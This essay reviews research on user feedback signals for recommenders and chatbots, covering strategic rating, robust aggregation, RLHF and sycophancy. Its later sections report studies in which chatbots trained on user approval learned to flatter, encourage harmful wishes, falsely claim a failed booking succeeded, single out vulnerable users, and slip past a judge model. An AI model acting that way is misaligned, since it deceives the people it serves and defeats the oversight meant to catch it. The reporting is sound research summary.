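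| Facebook removed some quality measures for a test group | Views of posts rose about 0.4% after one month | Activity was lower after two years |

Most launch experiments last one or two weeks. A team that judged these changes after that long would have rejected both of YouTube's and kept Facebook's. The initial losses were also small, which weakens the excuse that a company can't afford to try such changes.

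There is less public evidence for survey predictions. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence that settles the question. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. In 2021 it went further and stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, where the Twitter experiment found that engagement ranking served users worst.

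These examples come from company statements, leaks and people who work in the industry. Companies are more likely to keep and describe changes that paid for themselves, so the examples can't show what a typical change would cost. Retention is also the measure of success in these examples, so a change that helped unhappy users leave would appear in this table as a failure.

### Matching signals to uses

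| Signal | Good use | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Item survey answers | Comparing two rankings; checking other signals | Non-response and wording |
| Predicted survey answers | Adding a term to the ranking formula | Weak accuracy for individuals; inherits survey bias |
| Surveys about the whole service | Detecting specific bad experiences | Too noisy for small changes |
| Monthly review of past viewing | Finding regret | The system may have changed the person answering |
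| Anchor variable | Setting weights for clicks, likes and replies | Misses unwanted engagement that people don't reject |
| Return visits | Checking a ranking over months | Habit, friends and a longer horizon for influence |
| Plain-language requests | Learning goals that behaviour doesn't show | Few people may use them; they may feel effective without being so |
| "See less often" and similar buttons | Identifying unwanted items, including for other users | Low use and strategic reports |
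| Betting before a choice | Estimating the average value of an unfamiliar option | Cost; no guarantee for demand at a given price |
| Quality ratings | Demoting clickbait and similar material | Reflect the raters' or the company's standards |

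## Stopping users, creators and raters from gaming the system

A listener who knows that a music app learns from ratings may give a thumbs-up to a song she dislikes, to get more of that genre. A publisher may write a headline purely to win clicks, and a restaurant owner may leave a one-star review for a rival. All three are gaming the system, but the listener is trying to correct its picture of her taste, while the restaurant owner is trying to mislead other people. A defence that stops the restaurant owner may also keep the listener from making that correction.

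### What listeners do when they know what counts

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary users try to steer what a music recommender plays them later. The experiment varied what participants believed about the algorithm and whether it would choose music for them later. Both should affect how people behave if they are steering, and neither should if they are simply reacting to each song.

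The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person had two five-minute sessions with randomly chosen songs, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the recommendations. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

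People who thought ratings mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered. The group with no information fell about halfway between. The message about listening time didn't mention likes, so people who saw it apparently assumed that likes mattered little and used them less. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and clicked the player's other buttons 6.9 more times.

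Some participants may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That could explain part of the rise in likes, but not easily the extra clicks on buttons that nobody had mentioned. People who expected recommendations didn't respond more strongly to the information about what counted, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that they were using it to steer their recommendations. Cen and colleagues suggest that these people relied on what they had learned from apps like Spotify, where they assumed that likes work best. The evidence that people adjusted their listening time was also weak.

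In a follow-up survey, about 47% of participants described steering their recommendations on real platforms. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions, and the share varied widely between them.

Steering can make a platform misread its own experiments. For example, if a new ranking produces more likes than the old one, the platform may conclude that users prefer the new ranking, when they are actually pressing "like" more often to get the platform to show them something else.

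### Trying to be understood

One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved the band and punk music in general. The rating misreported their opinion of the song but correctly signalled that they wanted more music of that kind. Other participants ignored songs they liked for fear of getting too many similar ones, browsed privately, or kept several accounts. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist the suppression of marginalised identities. A platform that treated all this behaviour as fraud would discard some of its best evidence about what people want.

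Being understood in this way places a burden on users, which may be greater for people with unusual tastes. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a system that watches new users for a while, then decides what to show them from that point on. In the model, everyone likes mainstream content, the majority also likes one kind of specialised content, and the minority also likes another. The system does not allow for the possibility that users are steering it.

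Suppose a minority user likes 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of videos in her niche. In the model's units, watching the mainstream videos she likes is worth 0.3 to her during the first stage. But it creates a 19% chance that the system will observe her watching something mainstream and nothing from her niche, and so class her with the majority. Correct recommendations later are worth 1.8, so this risk reduces her expected value by 0.19 × 1.8, or about 0.35, which is more than the 0.3 she gains. She therefore does better to watch no mainstream videos, although she would enjoy nearly all of them.

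The first stage in this example is very short. With a longer history, she would almost certainly watch something from her niche, and she would have less reason to avoid the mainstream. Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, some users will distort their viewing if they care enough about future recommendations. They also show that, when there are two types of user, this harms others of the same type. If everyone in a group watches more stereotypically than their tastes warrant, the system learns the stereotype rather than their actual tastes.

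They propose three remedies:

- **Assume that minorities are larger than they look in the data.** This makes it easier for minority users to get their own content, but the system will misclassify more of the majority.
- **Promise to ignore content that everyone likes.** Users can then watch it without affecting their recommendations. The system loses some information, and the promise works only if people believe it.
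- **Change what new users see first.** Videos that are enjoyable and also distinguish between groups would be ideal, though a video that nearly everyone enjoys usually reveals little about any of them.

The researchers also surveyed 100 American TikTok users. About 60% said they acted to influence their feeds, and roughly 30% said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode. The online sample was small, but the answers suggest that the second remedy would change what people watch.

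Users with common tastes can also influence recommendations to help others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a system that explores too little to learn what minorities like. If majority users deliberately give niche items high ratings, under some conditions recommendations improve for the minority without getting worse for anyone. In the platform's logs, these ratings would look much like a coordinated attack.

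### When pretending costs more than it earns

A system can rely on what people say they want or infer it from what they do. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compares these two approaches in a simulation where a regulator pays people to cycle and adjusts the payment to each person. The researchers used records of trips in London to construct three types of traveller. Someone who already likes cycling gets nothing, a typical public transport user gets £0.15 per bike trip, and a typical driver gets £0.91, so a cyclist has a reason to pose as a driver.

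Under the first rule, the regulator immediately accepts whatever type the cyclist declares. She says she is a driver, goes on cycling as usual and collects £0.91 for each bike trip. Under the second rule, the regulator infers her type solely from whether she took the bike on each trip. To pass as a driver, she has to give up nearly all her cycling, because without payments the cyclist in the model bikes on about 52% of trips and the driver on about 4%. She also loses most of her chances to collect, because the regulator pays only for bike trips.

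The table shows how much the cyclist gains or loses over 18 rounds compared with behaving honestly, averaged over 100 simulated runs. The totals include both money and the value she places on travelling the way she prefers.

| The cyclist poses as | Regulator accepts her declaration | Regulator infers her type from her trips |
|---|---|---|
| A public transport user | £1.47 gain | £2.99 loss |
| A driver | £10.04 gain | £2.87 loss |

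When she poses as a driver under the second rule, the better payments are worth only £0.49 to her, but acting out of character costs her £3.36.

Araldo and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit she gets from better payments in round t:

benefit ≤ R × √(D × (t − 1)/2)

R is the difference between what the best and worst payments are worth to her. D measures how well a single trip distinguishes the type she imitates from her own. The limit is zero in the first round, when the regulator has seen nothing, and rises as she builds up a false record. It is lower when the types are hard to tell apart. A regulator that learns imprecisely therefore gives people less to gain by pretending, but it also personalises payments less well.

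The simulation assumes that the cyclist picks one false type and imitates it in every round. A shrewder cyclist might leave her bike at home until the payment rose, ride until it fell, and then repeat. Araldo and colleagues exclude this strategy, arguing that people don't plan in such a complicated way. But it isn't very complicated, and travellers could share tips online, so a regulator should simulate it too before relying on the result.

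Inferring preferences from behaviour deters cheating by making it harder to pretend, but it also makes it harder for honest users to communicate what they want, as Haupt's minority user finds. Whether a system takes people's word should therefore depend on who bears the consequences of a lie. If someone falsely tells a music app that they love jazz, only they have to listen to it, so the app can take their word. If the answer decides who gets public money or what other people see, it is safer to ask for evidence that is hard to fake.

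### Weights that creators will chase

Creators mostly want to change what other people see, and they respond to whatever a ranking formula rewards. Leaked Facebook documents described research in which European political parties complained that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out how a platform should weight likes, clicks and other reactions when creators respond like this. In their model, two creators compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one has the better item. Each reaction has three properties:

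- **Value-faithfulness (VF):** how much more of that reaction the better item gets, before anyone games it.
- **Noise (σ²):** the variance of the platform's predictions of the reaction.
- **Cost of gaming (A):** how expensive it is for a creator to obtain more of the reaction without improving the item.

The weights that most often rank the better item first are proportional to VF/σ². In an invented example, likes have a VF of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1, which gives 3. Clicks have a VF of only 0.1, but the platform has so much data on them that their variance is 0.02, which gives 5. Clicks should then get five eighths of the total weight, even though likes are the better indicator of value.

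This formula doesn't include how hard each reaction is to fake. At equilibrium, the effort that creators put into faking a reaction is proportional to its weight divided by A, the difficulty of faking it. If likes and clicks have equal weights and likes are four times as hard to fake, creators put four times as much effort into faking clicks. Faking is as hard for one creator as for the other, and the prize is the same, so both add the same amount to their scores and the order doesn't change. The user loses nothing, but both creators waste effort. Weights chosen for the creators' benefit would therefore favour reactions that are hard to fake.

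Even a platform that cares only about its users can't ignore gaming. The creators' efforts cancel only because the model assumes gaming is equally hard for all of them, but a publisher with a team of headline writers can win a click more easily than a lone blogger. The model also assumes that gaming leaves an item's value unchanged, which isn't true when a political party makes its messages angrier. The formula is a reasonable starting point, but the platform should then reduce the weight on any signal that some creators can fake much more easily than others, or that creators can raise by making their content worse.

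Milli and colleagues tested the formula on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed full value, and valued the other five reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They calculated weights from one month of 2017 data and used them to rank the next month's links. Weights that allowed for noise produced more value than weights based on faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction five times as much as an ordinary like. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the researchers hadn't designed the method to achieve either.

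The improvement in value depends on how the researchers defined value. The results on misinformation are more persuasive because they came from outside fact-checkers. But the links already existed, so creators had no chance to respond to the new weights. Testing how creators respond is difficult on a live platform because, if half of them face new weights, they still compete for attention with the other half, so each group's behaviour affects the other's results.

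### Why a few false scores can move an average

Nine people score a video 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean and the median (the middle score when sorted) are both 6. Two fake accounts then each give it 100, which raises the mean to about 23 but leaves the median at 6.

A site can prevent the worst of this by capping scores. With a maximum of 10, the same two accounts raise the mean only to about 6.7. But averaging still rewards exaggeration, because the person who gave an 8 and wants the published score to be 8 can raise the mean by reporting 10. If the site uses the median instead, the result in this example stays at 6 whatever this person reports. With other sets of scores, someone who wants a higher median could change it only by reporting a score below it, which would lower it.

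In general, taking the median makes honesty the best strategy when each person has a favourite result on a single scale and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Even a group of raters then can't all gain by coordinating false scores.

Honesty here means reporting the result one wants, which may differ from what one thinks of the item. A restaurant owner who wants a rival to have one star does best by giving one star, and this affects the median exactly as a real complaint would. The guarantee also covers only people with one vote each and a stake in the result. Someone who controls many accounts, or pays other people to use theirs, only has to outnumber the honest raters. Eight false scores of 100 would raise the median in the example to 8, which an honest viewer gave, but ten would raise it to 100. A site that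 uses medians therefore has to check that its accounts belong to different people.

The median resists extreme scores, but it is less precise than the mean when everyone is honest and scores scatter around the true value in a bell curve. Under those conditions, it takes about 157 ratings for the median to be as precise as the mean of 100. The median also limits the effect of extreme scores when they are sincere. If two of the nine viewers had found the video seriously harmful and given it 0, the other seven would still have decided the result.

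Weighting can give a liar extra influence too. In the earlier example of correcting a survey for non-response, five dissatisfied answers represented 500 people, so one false answer would have counted for 100 people.

### Items with few reviews

The median of one score is that score, so the median can't protect a new item. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) simulates how much damage one malicious reviewer can do in these conditions. The simulated site has 50 items of varying quality. Honest reviewers give accurate but noisy ratings of one to five stars, and are more likely to review items that already have high averages. The attacker submits only two ratings, five stars for the worst item and one star for the best.

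The damage was greatest when items had no earlier reviews, much smaller when each item had two honest reviews, and close to zero with five or ten. An early false rating also affects which items people later review. The worst item rises in the ranking and looks popular, while the best item becomes less visible and gets fewer of the honest reviews that would correct its score.

Fujisaki and Yang report that this targeted attack did more harm than one in which the reviewer rated many items falsely, but don't give the figures. Their explanation is that distorting everything at once flattens the differences in popularity that the attack depends on. If they are right, a site that looks only for accounts with many suspicious ratings will miss the more damaging attackers.

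Some simulated users were contrarians, who preferred to review items with low average scores. Making 10% of users contrarians prevented much of the damage, and adding more helped only a little. They were better at stopping the worst item from rising than at helping the best one recover. Instead of relying on contrarians, a site can show people new items regardless of the items' scores, and wait for several reviews before letting an average affect the ranking.

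Tournesol, a website where volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve to be recommended more, takes a related approach. Its developers proposed a "quadratically regularised median", which pulls every score towards a neutral value of 0 until enough people have voted. The video's score is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + w₁|z − x₁| + w₂|z − x₂| + …

where each x is one person's score, each w is that person's voting weight, and L sets how much influence a vote can have. Without the first term, this would be an ordinary weighted median. With it, a new voter can move the result by at most L × w, however extreme their score.

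If L is 0.5 and every voter has a weight of 1, a lone voter who gives 100 produces a score of 0.5. The same limit keeps scores low for good videos that few people have seen. Five honest voters who each give a 5 produce a score of only 2.5, and it takes ten of them to reach 5. An attacker can still move a score by using many accounts, so Tournesol also gives more weight to accounts it has reason to trust.

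### Agreement across opposed groups

On political questions, a large faction can outvote everyone else without creating any false accounts. Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections and context to posts, therefore looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors rate each other's notes, and the published algorithm fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

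The algorithm estimates viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for that support, and the note's helpfulness stays low. If both sides like it, the last term can't account for the support, so helpfulness rises. X shows the note when its helpfulness passes a threshold.

A simplified example shows why this is harder to game. Suppose 800 raters lean left and 200 lean right. Note A pleases 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and note B pleases 60% of each. A simple average favours A, by 74% to 60%. A balanced score, which averages each side separately and then weights the two sides equally, favours B, by 60% to 50%. If someone adds 500 false left-leaning accounts that all support A, A's simple average rises to 83%, but its balanced score rises only to 52%.

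An organised group could get round this by first rating unrelated notes the way its opponents do. The algorithm would then place the group's members on the other side, and their support for their own note would look like agreement between the two sides. Like the cyclist posing as a driver, they would have to act against their own preferences for a while, but a committed political group may be willing to do that for a few weeks.

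Requiring agreement from both sides excludes accurate notes that only one side accepts. The method must also wait for ratings from both sides while a false post spreads, and two groups can agree on something untrue. Requiring agreement makes more sense for deciding what to attach to a stranger's post than for learning what an individual values, since a person's values don't need their opponents' approval. The moral graph also omits judgements on which people disagree, and its designers claimed robustness only for well-meaning participants.

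### Raters who train AI systems

People who compare chatbot answers for a developer can also game the result. A rater who wants a model to favour one political view could exaggerate that preference in every comparison. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing training methods don't make honesty a rater's best strategy, and that a single strategic rater can pull the trained system arbitrarily far from what serves the group.

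Preventing raters from misreporting their preferences can provably make the outcome much worse for the group. In the worst case, any method that makes honesty every rater's best strategy does k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, the group might get a tenth of the benefit it could have had. As with the median, the difficulty is in accounting for how strongly people feel. Serving a group well sometimes means giving way to the person who cares most, but a method that does so gives everyone a reason to claim that they care most.

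One method limits how much raters can gain by lying, though they can still gain a little. It fits a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons and takes the median of each parameter across raters. It then chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. As the number of raters and comparisons grows, the result approaches the best possible policy, provided that the comparisons cover the kinds of answer that matter. The method needs enough comparisons from each rater to estimate that person's preferences separately, which is difficult if each rater sees only a few dozen answers.

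A developer has an advantage over a review site because it chooses its raters. It can recruit people with different views, limit how many comparisons each one supplies, and include some questions with known answers. Those questions will catch raters who are careless or who lie about facts, but they won't catch a rater who slants only their answers to questions that have no agreed answer, as many questions about values don't.

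## Training chatbots on user approval

Raters who answer honestly can still teach a chatbot to flatter people. Suppose a man shows a chatbot his plan to open a café, and raters compare two possible answers. One praises the plan, and the other warns him that he will run out of money in the fourth month. If the raters prefer the praise 60% of the time, a chatbot that learns from them will drift towards sycophancy. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, describes sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true and useful.

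### How approval becomes reward

Developers often turn comparisons like these into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(raters prefer A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

A 60% preference for one answer over another corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then raises the chatbot's expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight on that penalty and r is an answer's score, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

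If the original model praised the café plan 10% of the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, raising them from 1:9 to about 6.4:1. The trained chatbot then praises the plan 87% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the warning. With β at 1, it would praise the plan only 14% of the time. A small bias in the ratings can therefore stay small or come to dominate the chatbot's answers, depending on what *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls optimisation pressure. A developer can apply the same pressure without further training by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

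Users of a live product usually rate one answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparing two. Developers can train a model to predict these ratings, or use a training method that accepts single answers marked good or bad.

In either case, people rate an answer by what they feel and believe just after reading it. Praise can raise the rating by making them feel good, and concealment can raise it by keeping them unaware of a problem. For example, an answer that leaves out the fourth month will please a man who doesn't know there is a problem with it. As with the final objective, the chatbot therefore has an influence incentive whenever changing the person is the surest way to get a good rating.

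### A controlled test with simulated users

An early demonstration came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot on well-rated conversations as good examples and badly rated ones as bad examples, then repeated the process with the new version.

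| Task | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | Say that the booking succeeded, ask for more details, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
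| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too. In the booking task, the users' only weakness was that they couldn't see the failed tool call, which is true of most people who ask an assistant to do something for them.

It is less plausible that everyone would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy task with mostly sensible users. Background details implied that a few users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and gave harmful replies only to them, and still gave everyone else good advice. It did so even when the background details did not mention gullibility.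 The other 98% would have rated harmful replies poorly, but the chatbot could give different users different replies.

This kind of targeting is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98¹⁰⁰). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did worse. Training on gameable ratings often had no effect on their scores, which matched the original model's when 2% of users were vulnerable.

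### How far the safeguards worked

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, act as a judge and veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they wanted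 to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to recognise this as harmful. In the therapy and politics tasks, the judge removed most of the obvious cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this result doesn't show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. But it suggests that developers can't rely on finding an open admission of manipulation in the written reasoning.

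Paid raters are harder to target, because a chatbot usually has no information about which rater will judge it. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

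OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

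An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores the warning about the café at 1.0 and the praise at 0.8, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. The warning scores higher on the main signal alone. But if the main signal gets 60% of the weight and thumbs get 40%, the warning scores 0.80 and the praise 0.84, so the chatbot learns to flatter even though nobody has decided that flattery is good.

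The results of OpenAI's pre-launch tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good. But the trial counted thumbs ratings among its measures, which favoured a model trained to earn them. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

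Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase for some releases, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to keep using feedback but give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might catch regret that an instant rating misses, but it also means training could reward influence on users that takes longer to work.

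These accounts of the mistake come from OpenAI itself, which called its diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI shipped several changes together, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. It is better evidence about testing, since the update passed every numerical check OpenAI had.

### How real users rate harmful exchanges

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could weaken a user's judgement. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading individual users' chats. They checked for the risk that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a value judgement, or hand over a decision or action that depended on their values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed delusions about surveillance or wrote romantic messages that people seemed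 to send word for word.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, reports rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate and severe cases were most common in conversations on personal subjects, occurring in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

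The researchers then analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| Type of distortion | Conversations with moderate or severe risk | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
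| Actions | Above average | Below average |

So the man with the café plan may approve of the praise when he hears it and regret his approval once he has lost his savings. But if he blames his landlord and still thinks the plan was sound, his approval may last. Asking for ratings later helps only if people have found out what went wrong by then.

Ratings drop in the lower two rows partly because Sharma and colleagues often identified those cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The ratings also covered whole conversations and came only from people who chose to give them, and they don't show how the same person would have rated a better answer. Risky conversations became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be due to changes in the models, in the users, or in which users left ratings.

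Many users asked for the replies they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to them, so most of these exchanges don't fit the description of covert manipulation. Some people may want to defer to the chatbot, and a developer needs a reason to override that wish. The regret some users reported is such a reason, at least for messages they later felt weren't their own.

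A trained model also doesn't automatically pick up users' approval of risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over someone's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model (another name for a reward model), trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best reply. Choosing by its scores barely changed the rate of harmful replies, so the preference model didn't share the bias in raw thumbs ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

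### What flattering advice does to people

Ratings from a live service can't separate the effect of flattery from differences between people who seek it and people who don't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic advice about conflicts with other people. In two studies, participants who received sycophantic advice rated its quality higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

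One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. The effects held across a broad population, so the danger isn't limited to people in crisis. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with a friend or partner.

These experiments and the ratings of Claude support the simulations' central assumption that real people sometimes approve of answers that serve them badly. The 2% result has less support, because no deployed chatbot is known to have learned from live ratings to pick out vulnerable users and treat only them badly. But the conditions for this exist, since people tell chatbots a lot about themselves and many chatbots now remember it. Auditors should therefore compare replies to users in different circumstances, as well as checking the average reply.

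### Sycophancy without approval

Most sycophancy may not come from training on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. A base model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers (instruction tuning), and then from preferences. The table shows the results for OLMo 3, the only model whose scores on all three tests rose after instruction tuning.

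| Test of sycophancy | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise after instruction tuning in this table was on opinions, and most of it came in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

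Sycophancy is also hard to measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers conflates how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Later training mostly alters how firmly the model holds its answers. A model that becomes less sure of its answers will change more of them, even if a user's objection influences it no more than before.

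Companies may also have a commercial incentive to make chatbots flatter users, even without rewarding agreement. In the mathematical model of *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a company wants its chatbot to look reliable, and users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. The company therefore gains by shifting the chatbot's answers toward what users already think. Making users check every answer equally doesn't make the chatbot honest, because the company then gains by having it exaggerate.

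These results don't rule out user approval as a cause of sycophancy. The open models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, whereas the chatbots in the simulations learned repeatedly from the people they were talking to. Approval can also influence the earlier stage of training, because the example answers may come from existing chatbots that were trained on it. OpenAI says that it uses examples written by people and by existing models. But a developer who removes thumbs ratings and changes nothing else should expect some sycophancy to remain.

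### Letting raters see the outcome first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed a remedy for ratings that come too early. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the prediction. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, supplies an outcome before asking for the judgement:

1. A user asks the assistant for advice.
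2. The user decides what to do.
3. A simulator, which can be another language model, predicts what happens next.
4. An evaluator looks at the conversation and the outcome, and says which of two assistants served the user better.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these judgements in the usual way.

In the café example, the third step might simulate a letter from the bank in month four, and praise would no longer look helpful. The simulator may be wrong about the bank, but if it isn't given the assistant's response, the assistant can't raise its rating by making the forecast more optimistic.

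The main test was a shop where the assistant knew the products' features and the customer didn't. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer required, and not buying scored 0. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying a suitable television for $1,860 when the cheapest suitable one was $1,438 scored 0.77.

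Language models played the customers and evaluators during training. One assistant trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the value of its customers' purchases averaged −0.71. Training on ratings made with hindsight instead lowered average satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the average value of purchases to 0.18.

The researchers then tried two finished assistants on 200 people, who each made one imaginary purchase. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their product met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. They could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

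| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Anyone who launches a chatbot based on instant ratings could miss the difference in the other three rows, because the first row doesn't show it. Real people judged the finished assistants, so the benefit isn't limited to the simulation. However, the training feedback didn't come from real people, and the facts the judges saw afterwards were true ones from the product list, not a simulator's guesses.

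### What the simulator has to get right

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator, using the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model instead of one with 70 billion parameters. The average purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. This is encouraging, but predicting whether a television has the right resolution is easy compared with predicting how a breakup or a year of reassurance will affect someone. An assistant can't raise its score through flattery if the simulator ignores the conversation, but it will still learn the simulator's mistakes. For example, it will be too optimistic about new cafés if the simulator is.

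The simulation also has to run long enough. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps can miss up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ at 0.9, that is up to 31% after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty, but fifty steps are much harder to simulate accurately than ten.

Training with hindsight can also leave concealment in place. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended a suitable model at $950 and claimed that it was the only suitable one, although another cost $770. The simulated outcome covered only the chosen product, which worked, so the evaluator had no reason to complain. Showing evaluators the rejected options too would fix this in a shop, but nobody has a full list of the options in a marriage or a career.

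Hindsight also has the same weakness as the final objective. If an assistant persuades someone to want a worse life, an accurate simulation will show that person living it contentedly. The method is most useful when advice can turn out to be clearly right or wrong. When advice may change what people want, the method needs a separate baseline.

### What developers reported in 2026

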